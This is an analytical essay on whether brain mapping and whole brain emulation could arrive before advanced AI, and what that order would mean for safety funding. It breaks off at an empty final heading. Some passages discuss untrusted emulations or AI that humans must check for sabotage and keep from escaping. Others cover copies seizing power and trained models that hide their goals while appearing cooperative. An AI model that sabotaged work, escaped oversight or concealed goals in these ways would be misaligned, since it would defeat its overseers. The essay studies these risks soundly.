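# Can brain science mature before advanced AI arrives, and what the answer means for safety research

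## What brain scanning and brain emulation are, and why their timing matters for AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a brain on a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and turn the scan into a program that behaves as that brain would. Nobody has yet done this faithfully for any animal, not even a worm. Connectomics has the more modest aim of producing a connectome, a complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them. Most plans for emulation start from a connectome.

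Some people who worry about advanced AI (here, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) are interested in both brain scanning and brain emulation. An emulated person would have a familiar kind of mind, probably with human motives. Alternatively, a good account of how brains produce compassion might help engineers build something similar into a machine. Either approach may come too late to prevent harm if it matures after advanced AI arrives. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives two conditions under which work on emulation could be extremely valuable: other forms of AI must look very dangerous, and the research must make emulation substantially more likely to arrive before them.

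### Neurons, synapses and the sizes of brains

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when they excite it enough, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. At a synapse, a junction with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres, chemicals carry the signal to the next cell. A brain's wiring is the pattern of these connections. Its activity, or neural dynamics, is the pattern of spikes travelling through the wiring, and this activity changes from one millisecond to the next. Slower chemical messengers called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, alter how neurons respond to signals.

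The wiring also changes with use, and learning and memory depend on this plasticity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, sorts plasticity by timescale. Synapses strengthen or weaken for up to a few seconds, or more durably over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, neurons form new synapses and prune old ones. The slower the process, the more complicated its molecular machinery and the less scientists know about it. A frozen emulation, one without plasticity, would keep every synapse at its scanned strength. It could respond to the world but not learn from it. According to the memo, its behaviour would probably stay plausible for seconds or minutes.

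The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly's brain about 140,000, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion. These counts increase by factors of roughly 460, 500 and 1,200. A human brain has 170 trillion synapses, according to the memo. The table shows how far researchers had got with each animal by late 2025. Its sources are *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the report's website, and Schons's plain-language companion, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

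| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Wiring map at synaptic resolution | Share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 0.002 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | 0.08 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 0.04 | Complete, for one female brain and one male nervous system | About 1% |
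| Mouse | About 70 million | 420–460 | About 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 1–2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | Close to 0% |

As the last two columns show, the animals with finished maps are not the ones with the best recordings. The fly has a finished map but almost no single-cell recordings, while the zebrafish larva has the best recordings and no finished map. The worm comes closest to having both, but its recordings miss half the nervous system.

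### The 2008 roadmap and its premise

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, invited specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology to a two-day workshop on what emulating a human brain would take. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which they offered as a first draft. They thought emulation had an advantage over artificial intelligence as a research goal because one could tell how far away it was. One reason they gave for estimating when it would arrive was the risk that AI would overtake it.

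The roadmap separates emulation from simulation, and a footnote gives the distinction a mathematical form. Let a brain be in state *x* at time *t*, receive input *I*, move to its next state by a rule *f*, and produce output *O* by a rule *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A program with its own states and rules *simulates* the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the brain if it also follows the brain's internal rule, *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no copy would match the original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

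Here *x* includes the strength of every synapse, and *f* describes how neurons fire and how synapses change. A scan gives much of *x* at one moment, but it does not by itself give *f*.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer would recall the event or report no memory of it.

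Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that copying a brain requires far less theory than understanding one. Copying requires a database of the parts (the neurons, their shapes, the type and size of each synapse) and the local rules by which each part responds to the others. It doesn't require knowing why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if brains bind concepts together through synchronised oscillations, a correct model of the neurons and their connections would oscillate too, even if its builders didn't know what the oscillations were for.

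This depends on what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that there is a level of detail between the atom and the whole brain below which the particulars stop mattering. The logic of a computer program, for example, does not depend on the exact currents in the chip. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed the level between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of a cell. They thought capturing it would require images with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Sandberg and Bostrom list further assumptions, among them that scientists can understand the components well enough to model them and that a computer that is practical to build can run the result. They concede that emulation requires some functional understanding, since without it nobody would know which data to collect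 or how to test the model.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the shortcut exists and gives his reasons in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. In a discussion under the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he compares the problem to simulating a computer chip. He says that the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time if it simulates the chip transistor by transistor, and he concludes that one has to understand the logic of the algorithm. The comparison is evidence against copying at too low a level. It is less clearly evidence against copying at the level of neurons, because whether that level is too low is still in dispute.

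The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, but no program yet reproduces the animal faithfully. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on the problem, infers that a wiring diagram does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom could accept this, since they asked for both the parts and the rules for how they behave. The four decades without a faithful simulation suggest that the rules are harder to work out than the wiring.

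### Recording, mapping and modelling

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field again for researchers and funders, with help from several dozen experts. They cover the five animals in the table but leave out ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality, and treat plasticity and neuromodulation only briefly. They mention AI safety as one of several possible motives for brain emulation and take no side in the argument over AI, so their survey is evidence about the state of the technology. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Philip Shiu, one of the five co-authors, holds equity in Eon Systems, a company in the field.

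Work on brain emulation can be organised around three capabilities. The first is recording activity in a living animal. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This captures up to about a million neurons in a mouse, but usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but typically reach only hundreds or a few thousand cells. Because passive recording shows only correlations, researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to learn what effects they cause.

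Researchers map a brain's structure after death. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This correction, called proofreading, has been the main expense in mapping mammalian tissue. Electron images show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a synapse. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel so that a light microscope can resolve synapses, lets researchers label some of those molecules.

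To build the model, a programmer chooses equations for the neurons and connects the neurons according to the connectome. The equations may treat each cell as a single point or divide it into many compartments. The connectome doesn't specify many of the values the model needs, such as how readily each cell fires, so the programmer adjusts these until the model matches recorded activity. The programmer then tests the model on recordings that weren't used for fitting, or gives it a virtual body and compares its behaviour with the animal's.

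Sandberg and Bostrom had also named three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. They did not include recording from living brains. Its later addition matters a great deal for mammals, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording at single-neuron resolution in them for the foreseeable future. Emulating a mouse or human would therefore require a way to infer how neurons behave from how they look, and nobody has a reliable one yet.

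### Three things "mature" can mean

A working human emulation is the most demanding goal. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale runs from a model that only sleeps and wakes as a brain does, through one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, to one recognisable as a particular individual. A trustworthy digital colleague would need to reach at least the middle of that scale. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* counts only a program that behaves "truly as a human" over long periods. The 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues has a much lower minimum, which requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, varied cell types and realistic timing but does not mention plasticity. A program that cannot learn could meet that minimum, and may one day be announced as an "emulated brain".

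A complete mouse connectome is a data set, and Sandberg and Bostrom treat a full scan as a milestone but say it is not an emulation. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed by late 2025 was one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Projects then under way aimed at ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. The McGovern Institute cites estimates that mapping the whole brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

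A mechanistic account of a circuit is a theory of how its neurons, through their connections, produce a particular drive or reward. Byrnes cares most about what this report calls steering circuits, the largely inborn circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that he believes supply human drives. He describes them as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. There is no settled standard for what would count as explaining them. Jain and Lichtman (2026), two leading connectomics researchers, expect AI to help develop a new definition of "understanding" a brain, based on function.

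Any of these could arrive without the others. As Byrnes admits, a mouse connectome would not reveal which cells are responsible for compassion. Laboratories already explain individual circuits without a whole-brain map. If the 2008 premise is right, a human emulation could run without anyone understanding why it worked. A date for one is therefore poor evidence about another. In the discussion around *Digital people could make AI safer*, emulated people look a long way off, but the neuroscience behind them might be useful much sooner, for instance in better links between brains and computers.

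### Four positions

Supporters of emulation argue that copying a human mind before advanced AI arrives would give humanity a powerful intelligence whose motives are largely known. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) supports better brain mapping mainly for the steering circuits, which might show how to build an AI with humane motives. He hopes that the cortex's learning methods stay obscure for longer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that any serious attempt at emulation would first produce partial emulations, working pieces of human intelligence that AI developers could use. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, emulation will probably come after advanced AI, and emulated minds would cost too much and guarantee too little safety to justify funding them now.

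The camps overlap more than these summaries suggest. Byrnes largely agrees with the case against projects aimed at full emulation, and that essay's author allows that connectomics alone might be harmless. Byrnes suspects they disagree about how much sooner one should accept AI arriving in exchange for progress on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intended.

Other disagreements are more factual and concern how soon anyone can scan a whole mammalian brain, how much of its activity the wiring would predict, and when advanced AI will arrive. If AI comes first, it might finish the brain research itself, but it may not do so quickly enough to be useful. The answers matter to funders because they could spend the same money on other kinds of safety research.

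## The case for brain emulation before advanced AI

Supporters of emulation usually start by arguing that nobody knows how to write human values into a program, and that a powerful machine with other values could rearrange the world in ways that people would not survive. A copied person, they say, would already have human values. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name in this literature for AI at or above human level.) She acknowledged that human motives have downsides, and illustrated this with a picture of soldiers marching.

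Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, gave further reasons to trust an emulation more than an AI. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, and could screen an emulation for them. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm. The first emulation would also have only human-level intelligence, and none of the seven billion people then alive had managed to take over the world. Because the brain is messy, Eth expected an emulation to improve itself much more slowly than an AI could, which would give people time to stop a dangerous one.

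The comparison with seven billion people holds only until someone copies the emulation. Salamon pointed out that software can spread to all available hardware as fast as it can be copied, perhaps producing billions of copies, and that a clan of copies of one person could seize power through the economy or by hacking. Emulations are useful mostly because they can be copied, so their supporters can't simply rule out copying.

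### What emulated people could do about AI

Salamon's main example was an arms race. She said the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the nuclear bomb. If a country with a similar lead in emulation ran its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures before the rival caught up. This speedup would apply only to thinking. Experiments on AI systems would take as long as ever in calendar time, and computers would seem a thousand times slower to the emulated researchers. Salamon considered this an advantage because it would make experimental AI programs easier to keep track of. In an earlier abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she also argued that researchers with plenty of thinking time per unit of computing power would have reason to prefer deep theory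 to brute force.

Emulated workers might also weaken the motive for building AI. Firms want AI largely as cheap labour that they can duplicate, and emulations would supply much of that. At the workshop recorded in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Jacob Cannell argued that emulation makes economic sense only if scanning, imaging and running a brain cost no more in total than AI does. Critics doubt that the total would be that low. Faster growth could also cancel some of the benefit, because AI research might get a smaller share of a much larger economy and still end up with more money.

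Employers might also choose the wrong people to copy. Eth expected the public to favour unusually clever and ethical candidates. But he also considered the scenario in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which emulations become cheaper than human workers and employers copy whoever is most profitable. Hanson expects such workers to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and finds weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and better at coordinating. He also describes a far more competitive economy, and Eth accepted that its firms might skip safety measures when building AI.

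Finally, supporters hope that emulated people could improve themselves gradually while keeping their values. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code because it wasn't designed to be easy to modify. Researchers could still try small biological and educational variations and copy whichever worked. Each change risks shifting the person's values, but Eth replied that emulations would be careful because they would not want to become people they disapproved of. That is plausible for a well-chosen emulation. But most random changes to a brain do damage, so finding an improvement this way would mean producing many damaged copies, and a volunteer willing to do that to himself may not be as cautious as Eth assumed.

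### Shulman's question about untrustworthy emulations

All of this assumes that the first useful emulations will be good copies, which Shulman (2012) did not expect in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* Early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had altered, often in novel ways, until they worked productively. They could be intelligent without being stable, loyal or humane. A company or state that waited for better emulations would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage, and the longer the wait, the more likely someone would be to deploy the flawed ones.

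Shulman proposed having the untrustworthy emulations do the research needed to produce trustworthy ones, under human guard. Faithful emulations running on hardware a hundred times faster could do a development team's work about a hundred times faster. With untrusted emulations, people would have to check the work for sabotage and prevent escape, which they could do only at human speed. To use invented figures, if 5% of the work had to wait for a human supervisor, the project would go about 17 times faster instead of 100, cutting a five-year delay to under four months. If 50% had to wait, the project would go slightly less than twice as fast.

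The proposal would also work with an untrusted AI in place of the untrusted emulation. The steps would be the same, and the human supervisor would still be the bottleneck. The proposal therefore does little to show that emulation should come first, though it makes an emulation-first world look more manageable if the early copies turn out badly.

### Why a workshop that liked emulation advised against speeding it up

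Most people who considered the question early on thought whole brain emulation (WBE) would be the safer route. Salamon's abstract reports that in an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the vast majority believed emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. But after the 2011 summit, the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group, held a two-day workshop on the question and published a short report. The group's best guess, as quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report, was that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech".

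The two results are compatible, because someone can believe that a world with emulations would be safer and still think that funding emulation research is a poor way to reach it. The 2011 group described timing as the tiebreaker. They thought work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, which seemed worse. They acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had gathered the participants' opinions. When a reader asked whether the same reasoning counted against ordinary AI research, the institute said it did. It also agreed that some topics within emulation might still be worth accelerating.

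The participants were not confident about AI either. They gave humanity a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch came first, and two people in the online discussion thought even that was too high. Such low odds make almost any alternative worth considering, which helps explain why interest in the idea continued after the recommendation.

### Bostrom's second transition

The best-known argument against putting emulation first comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Eth explains it, the design of the human brain limits what an emulation can become. An AI designed from scratch has no such limit and would be more powerful, so someone will eventually build one. The world would therefore have to survive two dangerous transitions if emulation came before AI, but only one if AI came first, even if emulation followed. Eth found Bostrom ambivalent at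 first but eventually leaning towards AI designed from scratch.

Salamon accepted the premise. She described emulation as an unstable state, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones, and said that it would end either in AI or in some lasting halt to research. What matters, then, is whether emulation makes the later transition safer by more than it costs. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, *e* the risk from the arrival of emulation, and *b* the risk from AI once emulated people are there to help. Emulation first is the safer order if

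e + (1 − e) × b < a

On the workshop's odds, *a* is 86% if everything short of a good outcome counts as catastrophe. If emulation itself carries a 10% risk, emulated people need only reduce the later risk from 86% to about 84% for the detour to lower the total risk. If AI is fairly safe, with *a* at 10%, and emulation carries a 5% risk, they would have to cut the later risk roughly in half. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong for someone optimistic about AI but quite weak for the very pessimistic, who are the people most drawn to emulation.

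Eth expected *b* to be smaller than *a* for several reasons. Fast, able and well-chosen emulations would be the best people to design AI. They could also give an AI that learns values from people far more examples of human judgement, and more feedback. He argued that if a team of such emulations failed to make AI safe, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

In the online discussion of the 2011 report, one participant objected that emulation would speed up everybody. Safety researchers would gain thousands of subjective years, but so would people building AI carelessly. This would not improve the cautious group's odds unless it controlled most of the emulations, which seemed to the objector about as unlikely as solving the safety problem without emulation. Another participant replied that safety is the harder problem, so before emulation the cautious side needs far more resources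 than its rivals, whereas in a race for emulation a small lead might be enough. This participant added that the winner of that race would have no strong reason to hurry on to AI. The objector answered that the winner might do so anyway out of stupidity.

The objection is stronger than the reply under ordinary competition, because nothing about emulation favours careful people. The reply works where one group gets well ahead and stays ahead, as in Salamon's arms race, but the outcome then depends on who that group is.

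Bostrom himself has accepted similar reasoning. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that perhaps the most attractive path was to enhance human intelligence biologically first. He expected smarter people to build AI sooner, but thought this worth it on balance because more competent people would be overseeing the change. Eth has much the same hope for emulations. However, genetic enhancement does not produce a population that can copy itself overnight, and engineers don't also learn how to build minds from the research behind it.

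### Brain-inspired AI on the way to emulation

Bostrom wrote in the same article that efforts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. He disliked it because programmers could build it while only partly understanding how it worked, and he compared them to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers.

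Eth agreed that AI loosely based on the brain was the worst of the three routes. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen set of values, yet it would lack the compassion that comes with copying a whole person. He suggested that expected safety, plotted against similarity to a human brain, forms a J-shaped curve. Safety is middling for AI designed from scratch, lower for brain-inspired AI, and highest for full emulation, so stopping partway to emulation would be worse than never starting.

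One participant in the online discussion doubted that brain-inspired AI would come first, since getting from a simulated neuron to a mind might be as hard as getting from a transistor to a mind. The reply was that evolution has already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers will probably be able to simulate some of its simpler subsystems well before the whole. Such simulations are the partial emulations that *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns about.

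Eth therefore supported speeding up emulation only if doing so did not raise the chance of brain-inspired AI coming first. That condition is stricter than his own ranking requires. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome is 50% if emulation comes first, 30% if AI designed from scratch does, and 20% if brain-inspired AI does. Moving a percentage point of probability from scratch-built AI to emulation then gains twice as much as moving one to brain-inspired AI loses. Speeding up emulation would be worthwhile as long as it added less than two points to brain-inspired AI's chance of coming first for every point it added to emulation's. This calculation leaves out the 2011 workshop's concern that the push might also make all three technologies arrive sooner.

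A supporter of emulation needs to find research that helps emulation more than it helps brain-inspired AI. Salamon named three inputs to emulation (computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) but admitted that all three would also speed up brain-like AI. She was least certain about this part of her case. Eth thought nanoscale neural probes were a better candidate. These tiny devices would sit inside a living brain and record what happens within cells and synapses. He argued that emulation almost certainly needs such detail, because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, whereas AI developers who borrow general principles from the brain can do without it.

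The probes would also help brain-inspired AI overtake AI designed from scratch. Eth replied that emulation and brain-inspired AI use similar science and will probably arrive close together, while scratch-built AI may arrive at quite a different time. Speeding up the first two by a few years is therefore more likely to change their order than to change which of them beats scratch-built AI. The argument is sound if its assumption about dates holds. But if scratch-built AI is due fifteen years before either of the others, bringing emulation forward by five years doesn't change what arrives first, so the spillover does less harm and the investment in emulation also achieves less.

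Nobody has built the probes. They would face the physical limits on whole-brain recording that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, and would also have to record inside cells. The 2008 roadmap's alternative was to scan dead tissue and experiment on living samples, but Eth thought this was very unlikely to yield enough detail. If he is right about what emulation needs and the 2025 survey is right about what is possible, his proposed way of achieving a safe order of arrival is not feasible for now.

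### Winning the race, or holding AI back

The simplest version of the case is to accelerate emulation enough that it arrives before advanced AI, whatever AI developers do. A short lead could be enough, since emulated researchers running at a hundred times human speed would get a century of thinking from one year between the first good emulation and the first advanced AI. In May 2023, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds ambitious technology, brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to ask whether they could speed emulation up. It listed three conditions for the strategy: AI must not be very close, a concerted effort must be able to accelerate emulation a great deal, and the acceleration must not bring other serious risks.

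The speakers gave widely different timelines for brain emulation and advanced AI. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years, and thought a project could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than $100 million. David Dalrymple based his plan on advanced AI arriving in ten years. Lisa Thiergart, who works on alignment, said she had cut her estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five. Hanson suggested that an age of emulations might begin in the next century. One working group, which wanted models to include the brain's non-neuronal cells, allowed fifty years for a complete model. Only McIntyre's schedule fits comfortably inside the shorter AI forecasts, and it depended on AI methods learning to interpret a brain's structure from its scan, which nobody had shown they could do.

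The participants voted for the most promising projects, and the winners received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. First prize went to a survey of imaging methods. Third prize went to a plan to use brain–computer interfaces, which connect a living brain to a machine, to help with AI alignment before advanced AI arrives.

A year later, Foresight Institute (2024) gathered sixty experts in Berkeley to consider a wider range of approaches. These included detailed emulation, interfaces, ways of building empathy and other social traits into AI, and "low-fidelity" approaches intended to be faster and cheaper. One low-fidelity project from the 2023 meeting, with an estimated cost of about $10 million, would train a neural network on video and audio of a mouse's whole life and then check the result against a scan of the animal's brain. Cheaper methods may help emulation catch up with AI, but they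 give up some of the fidelity the safety argument depends on, since the reason to trust an emulated person is that it closely copies the original.

The conditional version does not assume that emulation would arrive before advanced AI without intervention. Governments or companies would agree to delay AI while researchers brought emulation up to standard. If advanced AI is ten years away and emulation thirty, the unconditional plan fails, while the conditional one requires a pause of a little over twenty years. One participant in the discussion of the 2011 report proposed something similar on a small scale. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the theory of how an agent should choose, because it might help careless AI builders as much as careful ones. He wanted others to stop too, until emulation or enhanced human intelligence arrived or AI proved so much easier that waiting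 was pointless.

A moratorium would answer part of Bostrom's spillover worry. The AI industry would still learn of partial results from brain research but would not be allowed to build on them, which would greatly weaken the 2011 workshop's tiebreaker. But the agreement would have to cover brain-inspired AI as well as today's methods, while still allowing the narrower AI tools that laboratories use to trace neurons. A cap on chips could also delay emulation itself, which probably needs more computing power than brain-inspired AI because it has to simulate so much detail. Without a cap, computing power would accumulate during the pause, and Eth warned that such a "hardware overhang" would make the first advanced AI more powerful or more numerous.

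Eth preferred speeding up protective technology to slowing down the dangerous kind. He thought commercial interests would resist a slowdown and researchers might come to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmism. If only careful developers stopped, careless ones would continue, possibly in secret. These objections are stronger against voluntary restraint than against an agreement that governments can enforce. But even an enforced pause would have to last until emulation was finished. If it ended early, AI developers would resume work with faster computers and a better understanding of the brain, and no emulated people would be available yet to help.

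## The case for mapping the brain's reward and social circuits

Byrnes argues for trying to understand how brains produce kindness, a narrower goal than emulating a brain. Safety researchers could pursue it without holding AI back for the decades it would take to build an emulation. He thinks better brain maps would help them, and that AI developers would learn little from the maps about how to build intelligence.

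### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a set of steering circuits. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, summarises the scheme. The learning system includes the neocortex and parts of the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts more or less blank and builds its picture of the world from experience. Byrnes roughly estimates that 96% of the brain learns from scratch. The steering circuits are inborn and determine what the learning system treats as good or bad. For instance, a baby finds sugar pleasant from birth but has to learn where the biscuits are.

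The mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, makes the division more exact. Such a program keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from a situation *s*. When it moves to a new situation *s′* and receives a reward *r*, it computes the error in its estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things went better than expected, so the program raises V(s). Some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like δ. Byrnes complains that neuroscientists with a gift for algorithms mostly study how this signal changes what the brain has learned. He wants to know how the brain computes *r*.

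In a textbook program, the programmer chooses the reward, *r*. Mineault and colleagues describe a much messier reward in the brain, with separate components for things including food, water, sleep, affection and social recognition. Many components saturate, so a drink stops being rewarding once an animal has had enough water, and they change over a lifetime. Researchers know the circuits for food fairly well, partly because drug developers want to treat obesity. They know much less about affection, social instincts and parental care, the drives Byrnes cares about. His plan is to work out the drives behind human moral intuitions, edit them and install the result in an AI.

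### Why better maps would favour the steering circuits

Byrnes's 2023 argument is about whether scientists come to understand the cortex or the steering circuits first. If they understand the cortex first, developers could build powerful brain-like learning programs and might want to make them compassionate, but nobody would know how. He would prefer that scientists understand the steering circuits first, ideally long before the cortex, but neuroscience seems to him to be heading for the opposite order. The cortex attracts most of the talent. It is also easier to understand because it has much the same structure throughout, whereas researchers have to work out each steering circuit separately.

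Connectomics could change the order because it would help explain the steering circuits more than the cortex. Byrnes thinks a map of the cortex would mostly record what the brain had learned and give only indirect evidence of how it learns, much like a copy of every connection strength in a trained artificial network. He also expects further maps of the cortex to add little because neuroscientists already have one mapped piece of mouse cortex and an enormous literature on how the cortex is laid out. The genome sets much of the wiring in the steering circuits, so a map of them would come closer to showing what he wants to know. A whole-brain map would also include all the obscure hypothalamic circuits at once, whereas few laboratories will trace one unless it bears on a well-studied disease.

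The last step in the argument is that the steering circuits would teach developers little about capability, since Byrnes locates intelligence in the learning system. An engineer who discovered how the brain computes a reward for affection would learn something about which motives to give an AI, but little about how to make it more capable. But motives and abilities are not fully separate, since curiosity and play are also drives, and both plausibly help young animals learn. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, recommends several ideas from neuroscience to address gaps in AI's abilities. One is learning at several timescales under the control of neuromodulators. The cells that release the brain's main neuromodulators are mostly in the brainstem, one of the regions Byrnes wants to map.

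Byrnes claims only that connectomics helps more with motives than with capability, so he could be right even if it helps somewhat with both. He and critics of emulation research disagree in part about how much it would advance capability.

### Five brains in five years

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years, with about $50 million for equipment and $100 million for running costs. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up temporary non-profit companies to solve particular scientific problems. Payne runs one of these, E11 Bio, which is trying to make brain mapping with light microscopes much cheaper. Both men also co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, so the two documents are not independent support for the same idea.

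The new organisation would map the brains of a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs. Tree shrews are fiercely territorial and more closely related to primates than the others are. Naked mole-rats live in colonies where most members help to raise the offspring of a few. By comparing the brains, Marblestone and Payne hope to find out which circuits all the animals share and which vary with social behaviour.

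| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Microscopes installed, sample preparation tested, and pilot images released at a scale of ten cubic millimetres |
| 2 | Complete connectome of a male mouse, with cell types and main neurotransmitters labelled |
| 3 | Reward circuits labelled, and an online viewer released for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Three more species mapped, and a public event held to search the maps for steering circuits |
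| 5 | Data finished, facility opened to outside users, and medical and computing uses planned with government agencies |

The schedule gives no year for the female mouse. It also allows two years for a task that will take 10 to 15 years, according to estimates the McGovern Institute cites.

The design is weak as an experiment because it includes only one brain for each species and sex. A difference between the vole and the mouse might reflect monogamy, some other difference between voles and mice, or a quirk of one vole. Comparing the vole with a closely related vole species that does not form pairs would isolate the social difference better than comparing it with a mouse. Five maps could suggest which circuits to investigate but not establish what those circuits do.

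### How a map would become a reward

Marblestone and Payne say a finished atlas would give AI laboratories a reference design for artificial motivation, but they do not explain how a laboratory would turn the atlas into that design. At least five steps seem necessary.

1. Anatomists find the reward and social circuits in the map. Researchers have traced separate components of reward in the fruit fly and some circuits for social needs in the mouse. Nobody has mapped the whole reward circuitry of any mammal.
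2. Experimenters establish, in living animals, what each circuit responds to and what it makes the animal do. They have got furthest with hunger, and the social drives are largely unproven ground.
3. Theorists turn the findings into a formula for *r*. Mineault and colleagues found surprisingly little research on how brains encode rewards that come from within. This step is unproven for any mammalian social drive.
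4. Engineers adapt the formula to a machine. A vole recognises its mate partly by smell, and a language model receives text, so somebody has to decide what should count as a companion or as distress. This is unproven.
5. A developer trains a large model on the new reward, and the model acquires the intended motive and keeps it in unfamiliar situations. This is unproven too.

If each step had an independent 70% chance of success, all of them would succeed about one time in six. A project that began in January 2027 and stayed on schedule would have its first mouse map at the end of 2028 and its last data at the end of 2031. Much of the experimental work on the circuits would still remain.

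Songbirds provide the best worked example of the third step. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire more when an attempt sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse, and researchers have traced this signal back to areas of cortex that learn the tutor's song. So a standard learned from another animal can drive the reward signal in a bird's own brain. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may acquire cultural values by a similar mechanism. If so, part of human morality lies in the connection between the steering circuits and a learned cortex, and a map of the steering circuits alone would miss it.

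The fifth step is open to an objection that Marblestone and Payne raise against current training methods. Developers now train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Marblestone and Payne object that this shapes outward behaviour but seems to leave hidden goals untouched, and they compare the result to a sociopath who passes as cooperative. A reward copied from a vole would also reach the model as a training signal, so it needs some defence against the same objection. Marblestone and Payne could answer that mammals learn from signals of this kind and mostly turn out cooperative. That is decent evidence that such signals can work in a brain, although they don't prevent every case of sociopathy.

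Researchers can learn some lessons from the reward system without a map. Neuroscientists already know that many drives saturate, and an engineer could give a program rewards that shrink as it collects more of them. Mineault and colleagues apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips converts the whole world into them. They expect that an AI with saturating drives would soon gain little from making more paperclips. It might still take extreme measures to make sure it got the few it wanted, but researchers can already use small programs to study whether it would.

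### The wider programme

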